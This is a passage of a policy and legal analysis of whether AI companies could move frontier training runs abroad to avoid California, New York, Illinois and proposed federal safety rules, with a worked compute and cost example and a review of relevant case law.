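# Would AI developers train frontier models abroad to avoid domestic safety rules?

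## What does it mean to train a model abroad to avoid safety rules?

Offshore training means training an AI model in a country other than the one where its developer has its headquarters. Companies consider it mainly because electricity, capital and quick construction are easier to find in some places than in others. Several US states and the European Union now put safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a developer that trains its models elsewhere might fall outside some of those duties. Training offshore to avoid them would be a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a stricter rule does not apply to it.

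The rules mostly require planning and disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state measures in California, New York and Illinois have the same core requirement as rules in other countries. Developers must adopt and publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they test for severe risks and limit them.

### Training runs and how the law measures them

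A training run is the computation that produces a model. Specialised chips process enormous amounts of data for weeks or months, slightly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, at every step. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that recent frontier runs used around 10^26 calculations, known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, a run of that size would take about 400 million years.

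The final training run is the last stage of a longer process, and developers use many times as much computing on experiments, failed approaches and models they never release. In Ostrovsky's figures for OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development computing. A company that sends only its final run abroad therefore keeps most of that computing at home.

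"Frontier model" has no generally agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to the best existing models, on the danger a model could pose, and on training compute, the total FLOP used to train it. Legislators have mostly chosen compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes compute thresholds as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Its examples are 10^26 FLOP in a former US executive order and 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act. The US state laws also use 10^26 FLOP.

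Geography plays no part in the count. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a standard formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the run achieves. The total counts compute for the main run, fine-tuning and privately generated training data, but not for evaluations or failed experiments. The chips' location doesn't affect the total, so a developer cannot get below a threshold by doing part of the training in another country. A move abroad can, however, change whether the law that contains the threshold applies to the developer at all.

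### Why electricity pushes sites abroad

Where a run of this size can happen depends largely on the supply of electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from November 2025, estimated that AI data centres in the United States would together need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generating capacity. Distance from customers matters much less, because no customer is waiting during training. Even once the model is in use, a signal takes roughly 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words.

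So a developer can put a training run wherever a large supply of electricity becomes available first. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes problems that push developers to build outside the United States, including grid connections that take years in some regions, slow permits and growing local opposition. Some other countries offer abundant energy and quick permits, and Gulf states also have sovereign wealth to invest. The same paper notes that the United States is still one of the fastest places in the world to get power to a data center, so the pressure to go abroad depends a good deal on the region and the project.

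### Moving the run, moving the company, withholding the product

People who warn that AI companies will "leave" can mean different things. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using cloud companies to help enforce AI rules, distinguishes businesses that relocate from those that only move their workloads to a place with lower standards. A developer can also stay where it is and not offer its product in a market with strict rules.

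Moving only the training run is the least disruptive of these options. The headquarters, staff and customers stay where they are, and the company builds or rents a data centre abroad. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported in November 2025 that the Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres because US export controls had made the better Nvidia chips almost unobtainable in China. This shows that a company can train a model abroad without relocating, but it is not a precedent for escaping a domestic safety law, because the rule they were working around was a foreign one about hardware.

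Moving the company abroad is a much bigger step than training a model there. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a developer wanting real independence from Washington would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, and that the US executive could stop it. That argument is about leaving the country. A Californian company that rents a data centre in Abu Dhabi has not left, and its managers, bank accounts and investors all remain within reach of American courts.

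Withholding the product requires no relocation, but the developer loses revenue. Some partial measures are cheaper. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe a hypothetical company that runs its AI outside the EU, has a human or an ordinary program process the output there, and sends only the result to European users. The company would then argue that no AI output had entered the EU. The AI Act's drafters foresaw part of this scenario.

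### Intended avoidance and accidental gaps

Training a model abroad can defeat a safety rule even if no one planned it. Yew and colleagues call the planned kind "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, and offer a useful test for it. The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its purpose, and leave the firm better off than obeying would, for example through lower compliance costs. Ignoring a duty that does apply is evasion, wherever the chips are, because it breaks the letter of the law.

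Suppose instead that a developer trains in the Gulf because it can get power there two years sooner, and its lawyers later notice that some duty at home refers only to training within the state. The developer hasn't broken the wording of the rule, and the rule's purpose may well suffer, but the company went abroad for electricity. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses this type of weakness, where a rule relies on a proxy term that fails to serve its purpose. "Training in this state" might be a fair proxy for "training by a company this state can supervise" while local companies train locally, but not once a power shortage leads them to train elsewhere.

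Whether a developer trains abroad for the electricity or to exploit a gap in a safety rule, the public gets a model that nobody supervises under that rule. The motive matters once legislators close the gap, because a developer that went for the electricity has little reason to leave, while one that went to avoid the rule will look for another gap.

A reasonable test of intent is whether the company would have chosen the same site if the home country's safety rules had also applied to models trained there. Outsiders can seldom observe this directly, and a company may have several motives. But they can look at the timing of the decision, what the company told legislators and, most importantly, whether it accepted a site with worse power, cost or security than one available at home.

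### Four facts that can bring a model under a law

A law governs conduct only when some fact, which lawyers call a connecting factor, links the two. Four connecting factors matter for AI training.

One type of rule depends on where the work is done and covers what happens on a state's territory. Companies have long used the location of servers to argue that nothing happened there. Yew and colleagues recount how Google, facing a claim under Illinois's biometric privacy law, argued that its conduct had taken place in the cloud and on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois IP address. Training is even harder to place, because the chips may be in Abu Dhabi while the engineers who wrote the code and watch the run are in San Francisco. The run could also be split between distant sites. Epoch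 AI's *AI energy use* page lists a study of a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart.

A law can instead cover developers based on where they are headquartered or incorporated, how much they earn, or how much they spend on research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a reason to prefer this approach that is unrelated to geography. Rules based on a model's features, such as its training compute, may go out of date quickly because more and more of a system's capability comes from the software around the model and the computing it uses when it runs. The choice among these developer criteria also matters for arbitrage, since a company can move its headquarters more easily than it can give up its revenue.

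Product regulators are most familiar with rules that apply based on where a product is sold, regardless of where it is made. The EU's AI Act largely works this way. The weakness of this approach is that a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling anything.

The last factor is the origin of the chips. US companies design and sell almost all advanced AI chips, as the news site Transformer pointed out in late 2024, so the US government can block their export or attach conditions to it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. Oddly, training offshore is what brings this factor into play, because chips sent to the Emirates may need an export licence that they would not need in a Texan data centre.

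The table takes each move alone and each type of rule in its pure form.

| Move | Rule tied to place of the work | Rule tied to the developer's identity | Rule tied to place of sale | Rule tied to origin of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the training run | Escapes | Still applies | Still applies | Applies, through the export licence |
| Move the company | Still applies | Escapes, if the rule turns on headquarters | Still applies | Still applies |
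| Withhold the product | Still applies | Still applies | Escapes in that market | Still applies |

The search for electricity makes developers likely to train abroad, but doing so avoids only rules that depend on where training takes place. Statutes often combine factors, such as a compute threshold, a revenue test and some link to the state, so whether training abroad avoids them depends on their wording.

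### A worked example

For example, a company with headquarters in California and annual revenue above $500 million might train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the United Arab Emirates, use it internally for six months, and then sell access to it in the United States and the EU.

The Californian company's model exceeds both the American and the European compute thresholds, even allowing for a large error in the estimate. The European Commission lets developers estimate compute to within 30%, but errors can be larger. *Thomson* (2026), which covers a family of much smaller models, reports a total 2.2 times higher using measured chip utilisation than assuming 30% utilisation. If the true figure for the Californian company's model were lower by that factor, it would still be about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, above both thresholds.

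The physical size follows from the formula. Assume H100 chips, a widely used Nvidia model, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a run of 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds:

3 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 96,000 chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the other hardware in the data centre roughly doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. For 96,000 chips this comes to about 135 megawatts, or a little over 160 with cooling and power conversion.

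The assumed speed is about 40% of the chip's peak, in line with *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta reports 380 to 430 trillion operations a second per chip on clusters of up to 16,000 H100s. Chips in smaller clusters can run faster. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion per chip on 128 chips, and at that rate 69,000 chips would be enough. A longer run would also reduce the number of chips needed. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Over nine months, the same training would need about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts.

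A training run of about this size has already happened. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million to train. The example needs 208 million H100-hours, or a little over $400 million at the same rental price. Grok 4 is the largest run in Epoch AI's records, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so the example is probably somewhat small for a frontier run in late 2026.

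It would also fit Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 plans to build. *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts should operate that year. The wider five-gigawatt campus is less certain. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government is reworking its plan after the Iran war.

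But according to Ostrovsky, xAI brought almost exactly 135 megawatts online in Memphis in 122 days. If a company took a run of this size to the Gulf and said it had found no power at home, I would be somewhat sceptical. The explanation is more plausible for larger runs, because the power needed for a frontier run has roughly doubled every year, and three more doublings would take this example past a gigawatt.

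Whether a safety rule covers a model depends as much on the stage at which the rule applies as on where the model is trained. Training takes three months and internal use another six, so the first sale comes about nine months after the run begins. A rule that applies only once a model is sold would not cover it before then, even though the company's own staff in California may have been using it for half a year.

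## Do the California, New York and Illinois laws cover a model trained abroad?

Three US states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers, and none exempts a model because its developer trained it abroad. California's law applies most clearly to the Californian company in the worked example. New York's also requires some link between the model and the state. Illinois's law is worded very broadly, but a court may well read it narrowly.

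California acted first, and New York and Illinois modelled their laws closely on its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the attorneys Pozza, Scott and White (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

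The laws rely on disclosure, so no state official has to approve a training run or a release. John Bailey compares the laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Relying on disclosure also matters for offshore training, because a company can write and publish a document at its headquarters wherever its chips are.

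### What the scope clauses cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition sets no requirement on where the training takes place or where the company or its customers are located. A Californian company that trains a model on rented chips in Abu Dhabi has "trained" it in the ordinary sense of the word, and "initiated" would also cover a company that paid a contractor to train it. The definition includes developers who intend to use that much compute, so the law applies from the start of a large run.

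Most of the duties and all of the fines apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The other two states use the same figures.

New York's definition of a developer is almost identical, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Any one of these is enough. A company that trains a model in the Emirates and then sells access to it in New York has deployed the model there. If engineers in its Manhattan office wrote some of the training code, it has probably also developed the model partly in New York.

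Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. The statute is broader and covers models developed, deployed or operating in whole or in part in the state. The difference matters before release, when the law can cover a model only if it is developed or operating there at least in part. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* includes all three alternatives. The act doesn't define how much work counts as "in part", but it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules on such points.

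New York's clause also leaves a gap for a company with two models. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original bill covered distilled models and the final act doesn't. A company could therefore train a very large model in the Emirates, keep it out of New York, and sell New Yorkers only a small imitation whose own training stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The act would then cover neither model, but SB 53 would still cover the large one because the company trained it.

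Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. The act has no general scope clause, and the words "in this State" limit only its registration duty. Under that duty, from January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement every year and paying a fee. New York has nearly the same duty, with renewal every two years. Illinois could argue that because the legislature limited the registration duty to the state, it chose not to limit the others. A developer would reply that the legislature took the same limit for granted in the other duties.

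The registration statements list a developer's owners, its contacts and its offices in the state, but not its data centres. None of the three statutes requires a developer to report where it trains or that a run has begun, so officials in Sacramento could receive every document due under SB 53 without learning that a run took place in the Emirates. New York's office could probably require this information itself, because the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. California's legislature gave its agencies no comparable power, but it did tell the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the main definitions every year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

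### Which duties apply when the training happens abroad

All three laws mainly require developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover all the developer's frontier models, including the risks of using them internally and the security of unreleased weights. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so a company that promised certain protections for its weights would break the law if it used an Emirati data centre without them. But the company writes the framework itself, so it could make only general commitments that any site would meet, or lower its security standard before the move, as long as it published the change with a justification within 30 days.

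A second document, the transparency report, is due when the developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. California's law doesn't require the third party to be in California, so a release only in Europe would also require a report. Giving a data-centre operator access in order to train the model doesn't count as deployment, because the definition excludes access mainly for development or evaluation.

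Before release, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack it carries out without human oversight. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer chooses in California but state officials must agree to in New York and Illinois.

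The incident-reporting rules apply wherever the harm occurs, but they don't cover every theft of a model's weights from a foreign site. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights from the data centre in Abu Dhabi, the developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states unless it led to such harm.

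Only Illinois requires an independent audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its framework, release reports and other disclosures. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the act gives no explicit right to inspect a data centre. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises, which could be in San Francisco. An auditor could therefore complete the work without seeing the foreign site, although a good one would presumably want to check whether the developer keeps its security promises there.

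A host country's secrecy rules would not easily excuse a developer from publishing. All three laws let a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but they don't list compliance with foreign law as a reason. But a company could probably describe much of what an Emirati partner wanted to hide as a trade secret.

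### The worked example before and after release

Suppose the Californian company starts training a model in the Emirates in January 2027, begins using it internally in April and sells access from October. Nobody in New York or Illinois works on the model before it goes on sale. The table shows how each law's wording applies to that model, leaving aside whether a court would enforce it.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
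| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish and follow a framework | From the start of training | From release | From January 2028 |
| Publish a report at release | October 2027 | October 2027 | October 2027 |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | From April 2027 | From release | From April 2027 |
| Report critical incidents | Before and after release | From release | Before and after release |
| Undergo an independent audit | No duty | No duty | Every year from 2028 |
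| Protect whistleblowers | Before and after release | No duty | Before and after release |

During the six months of internal use, California should receive two quarterly summaries if the company has assessed the risks. New York would receive nothing about this model until October, unless the company let its New York staff use the model in April, because it would then arguably be operating partly in the state.

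Moving the training run to the Emirates would not change any entry in the table. The company would have the same duties if it trained in Texas. If it trained in New York, that state's duties would start in January, but the company could avoid that by training in Texas, so it is hardly a reason to leave the United States.

The fines are small compared with the cost of a run. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about 0.25% of the example run's cost of roughly $400 million. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would be embarrassing, but compliance is also fairly cheap. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed and that the laws that passed were modest and mirror what the industry already does. Accepting a worse site abroad to avoid these duties would probably lose a company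 money.

### Are staff at the foreign site protected?

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Most engineers don't qualify, even in the United States. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees for telling the authorities, or a responsible colleague, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or use a contract to prevent such a report. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

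Neither definition mentions where the employee works. California's law requires developers to inform all covered employees of their rights, which they can do by posting a notice in every workplace they maintain and periodically notifying remote workers. An employee can seek an injunction in any county where the developer does business. On this wording, a safety engineer in Abu Dhabi who works for the Californian company could seek an injunction in San Francisco.

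A court might still refuse. In *North Alaska Salmon v. Pillsbury* (1916), the California Supreme Court held that the state's workers' compensation law did not cover an employee hurt in Alaska, because state laws ordinarily have no force outside the state. The engineer's best answer would be that the retaliation happened in California, because managers in San Francisco made the decision to fire them. That argument is reasonable for someone who is on the Californian payroll and reports to the head office, but much weaker for someone an Emirati subsidiary hired locally.

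People who work for the owner of the data centre probably have no protection under either law, because the protection covers a developer's employees and their employer only hosts someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly reads New York's definition of a developer as excluding companies that merely host or use models others have developed. This gap matters when a developer trains abroad in a rented data centre, because the operator's staff may be the first to notice a break-in or an unauthorised copy of the weights. The same gap exists in a rented data centre in Texas, but workers there can at least rely on other American laws.

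### How the laws count affiliates

A company could not avoid the duties by giving the run to a new foreign subsidiary with no revenue, because the $500 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The Emirati subsidiary would be a large frontier developer from its first run, and so would its parent if the parent initiated the training.

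A joint venture is harder to classify because none of the laws defines "control". If an American developer and an Abu Dhabi investor owned a training company in equal shares, lawyers could disagree about whether either controlled it. If neither did, the owners' revenue would not count, and the venture might stay below the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers. The American company could avoid the large-developer rules this way only if it had not itself trained the model or initiated the training.

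The laws add up revenue across a group but do not expressly add up compute. In California and New York, the person must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose four subsidiaries each carried out a quarter of the example run, one after another. Training would have used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in total, making the finished model a frontier model, but each subsidiary would have used only 7.5 × 10^25, too little to pass the threshold. California could argue that the parent initiated the whole run and used the compute through its subsidiaries, and the California Legislature instructed courts to interpret the act liberally. New York would have a stronger argument, because its definition of a person includes a group of persons acting in concert. Illinois uses the same definition.

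### Would a court accept that state law applies?

Courts generally presume that a state's statutes don't govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature has indicated otherwise. The California Supreme Court restated this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), a case about overtime pay. SB 53 doesn't mention foreign conduct, so a developer could argue that the law applies only to conduct in California and doesn't cover a training run in Abu Dhabi.

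This argument is weak against most of SB 53, because the law regulates what a company publishes and reports about its models, not the training run itself. A Californian company does its publishing and reporting in California. In *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), the same court held that the presumption didn't stop investors in other states from suing under California securities law, because the share manipulation had taken place in California. A developer would have a better argument if the state accused it of breaking its own framework through something that happened only at the foreign site, such as a guard leaving a door open.

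Illinois would have more difficulty. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), its supreme court held that the state's consumer fraud law applies only if the relevant events occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Google relied on the same limit in the biometric privacy case. If a Californian company trains a model in the Emirates and uses it only internally, almost nothing happens in Illinois. The state would have a much stronger case once customers there can buy access, but a court might still doubt that Illinois can demand summaries about a different model that the company never released.

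The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states and with foreign countries. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against such commerce or burden it excessively, a further limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. MultiState suggests that New York's scope clause could help the RAISE Act survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge, and notes that California's law has no such scope clause.

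The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and nearly all pork sold there comes from other states. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. After *Ross*, a developer can't overturn SB 53 merely by showing that it affects how the developer trains models in Abu Dhabi.

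Two other arguments remain available after *Ross*. Under the first, a court can strike down a law whose burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, but the justices disagreed about how to apply the test, and several thought the burden on farmers was substantial. The burden of SB 53 is mostly paperwork, and the legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so this challenge looks difficult.

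The other argument concerns companies with no real link to the state. The *Ross* opinion distinguished California's pork rule from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A Texas company that trained a model in the Emirates and never did business in California would fit the definition in SB 53, but California could hardly enforce the law against it. The Californian company in the example can't use this argument. A developer that carried out a threat to leave California might be able to use it, but only if it also gave up its Californian customers.

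*Ross* was about trade between states, and courts are sometimes stricter about foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because the tax could prevent the United States from "speaking with one voice" in foreign trade. The court was more lenient in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), when it let California calculate a multinational's tax from its whole group's worldwide income. Counting foreign affiliates' revenue to decide who has to publish a safety framework is a much smaller intrusion than using their income to calculate a tax.

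The most awkward precedent for California is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). A California law required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four because it interfered with agreements that the president had made with European governments. Like SB 53, the law required companies in California to disclose information about activities abroad, but the decision depended on a conflict with specific foreign policy. A developer might have a similar case if the federal government signed an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on safety information from American-run data centres.

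A state can't enforce even a valid law in its own courts if they have no jurisdiction over the company it sues. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine plaintiffs sued the German carmaker in California over the conduct of its Argentine subsidiary, and the Supreme Court held that courts in California could not hear the case. Outside its home, a company can generally be sued in a state only over claims related to its activities there. An Emirati subsidiary that only trains models might therefore get a Californian lawsuit dismissed.

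California's attorney general, the only person who can sue for the fines, could still sue the parent in San Francisco for what it did itself. Ownership alone doesn't make a parent liable for a subsidiary's acts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), so the attorney general would need evidence that the parent initiated the training. The contract for the chips or instructions from the head office would probably be enough. Even if those documents are in Abu Dhabi, a court can order a company to produce records it controls abroad.

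Most developers may never test these limits. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many of them to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with the EU's data protection law. This is plausible for release reports, because a company can use the same report in every market. It's less certain for internal use, where there are no customers and outsiders can't easily see whether the company complies.

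### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The larger threat to the three laws comes from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and attached conditions to broadband funding. According to UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?*, the order's reasoning is that excessive state regulation obstructs innovation and that 50 different sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups. The White House then proposed a federal framework in March 2026. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) recounts that the administration named the RAISE Act among the state laws it considers a danger.

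An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law, and after *Ross* the commerce argument is hard to win. The order is also weak evidence of a single national policy, because the Supreme Court held in *Barclays* that executive branch statements without the force of law could not invalidate California's tax. Congress could override the states much more easily. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal, and SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

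A successful federal challenge to these laws would free a developer from the same duties whether it trained in the Emirates or in California. A company that expects such a challenge to succeed therefore has even less reason to move a training run abroad to avoid the laws.

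## What federal duties follow a US developer abroad?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier developers. No federal statute requires them to publish a safety framework, report a training run or let the government test a model before release, wherever they train it. A developer therefore currently avoids no federal safety duty by moving a training run abroad. Export controls on chips and emergency powers over companies can apply to a foreign project, but neither is a general safety rule for AI developers.

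Some general laws already apply. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers. Since 2006 its statute has expressly covered deception in foreign commerce if it is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States or involves material conduct there. If the Californian company in the worked example lied to customers about the security of its Emirati data centre, the commission could act, but the law doesn't require the company to promise any security.

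### How courts decide whether a federal statute applies abroad

Congress can regulate Americans anywhere in the world. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines on an American in France who had ignored orders to come home and testify. Courts presume that federal statutes, like state laws, do not apply abroad, so the harder question is usually whether Congress meant a particular statute to apply there.

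The presumption against extraterritoriality can keep a statute from applying abroad even if the statute mentions foreign trade. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), an American working in Saudi Arabia for a US company sued it for discrimination. The civil rights statute covered employers in commerce between a state and "any place outside thereof", but the Supreme Court held that this wording didn't clearly extend the statute to work abroad. Congress amended the statute the same year. It now protects US citizens who work abroad for American employers, and it attributes discrimination by a foreign company to the American employer that controls it.

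*Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) gave the presumption against extraterritoriality its standard wording: "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none." The court also repeated that a general reference to foreign commerce is not a clear indication. The AI bills in Congress rely on such a reference.

Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad. If it doesn't, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning what it mainly regulates, and checks whether the relevant conduct took place in the United States. In *Morrison* the focus was the purchase and sale of shares, so investors who bought shares in Australia lost, even though part of the alleged fraud happened in Florida.

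A federal disclosure law, like SB 53, would probably apply because the company does its reporting at home. A law that banned or licensed large training runs would be easier to challenge because the chips are in Abu Dhabi. The government would have to argue that engineers in San Francisco were carrying out the run.

Congress can avoid that argument by stating that a law applies to US persons, which usually means citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law. It did so in 1998 for foreign bribery, so the law now covers bribery by US persons even if every act takes place abroad. A foreign subsidiary usually isn't a US person, so Congress sometimes has to add subsidiaries separately. In 2012 it extended sanctions on Iran to foreign companies that Americans own or control, and made the American parent liable for the penalties.

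### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The federal government briefly had a reporting scheme for large training runs. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order defined these partly by their broad training data, wide range of uses and size of at least tens of billions of parameters. An interim threshold limited the duty mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures, safety test results and who held the weights. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence.

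In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. It would apply to any "covered U.S. person", meaning a US citizen or permanent resident, anyone located in the United States, or an entity organised under US law, "including foreign branches". Such a person would have to notify BIS if it was "conducting any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations", or if it was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, or if it planned to do either within six months.

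The rule set no condition on where training took place, so it would have covered runs abroad. The Californian company would have had to notify BIS in 2026 of the run it planned to start in the Emirates in January 2027. BIS would then have sent questions on matters such as the site's physical security, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. None of the three state laws requires such advance notice to officials.

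The test for clusters would have worked less well abroad. The example's 96,000 H100 chips peak at a combined 9.6 × 10^19 or so operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision, just under the threshold, but at twice that at 8-bit precision, which would put them over it. If the company rented the chips from G42, it could argue that it had never come into possession of the cluster, and G42 is not a US person.

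A subsidiary organised under Emirati law would have been outside the definition too, unlike a branch, which is legally part of the American company. BIS could still have argued that the parent, or its engineers in San Francisco, were conducting the run. No court considered these questions, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and BIS never finalised the rule. Even in force, the rule would have given BIS information but no power to stop a run.

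### What the 2026 proposals would cover

Members of Congress proposed several replacements in 2026. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, sets no condition on where a developer trains, and neither do the reported terms of the other three plans in the table.

| Plan | Stage | What triggers the duties | Effect on the state frontier laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Being a developer above set thresholds | Overrides them for three years |
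| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee, July | Being a developer above set thresholds | Overrides them with no end date |
| Senate draft | No public text, September | Designing an advanced model, and releasing it | Overrides them |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November | Being a frontier developer | Lets states go further |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's main definitions largely follow those in the state laws, which apply based on who trained the model. LawAI notes that the draft would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and put it in charge of a system of independent audits.

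The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call points out that the draft doesn't distinguish federalizing laws from preempting them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording could displace all three laws.

In July the same sponsors turned one part of the draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. By early September, the bill had gone no further than referral to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

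### The FRONTIER Act and a run in the Emirates

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started training one. The Californian company clearly fits this definition. Most duties apply to large developers, which together with their affiliates have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The company meets both thresholds. On Ostrovsky's figures, its $400 million final run implies more than $1.6 billion of spending on research computing.

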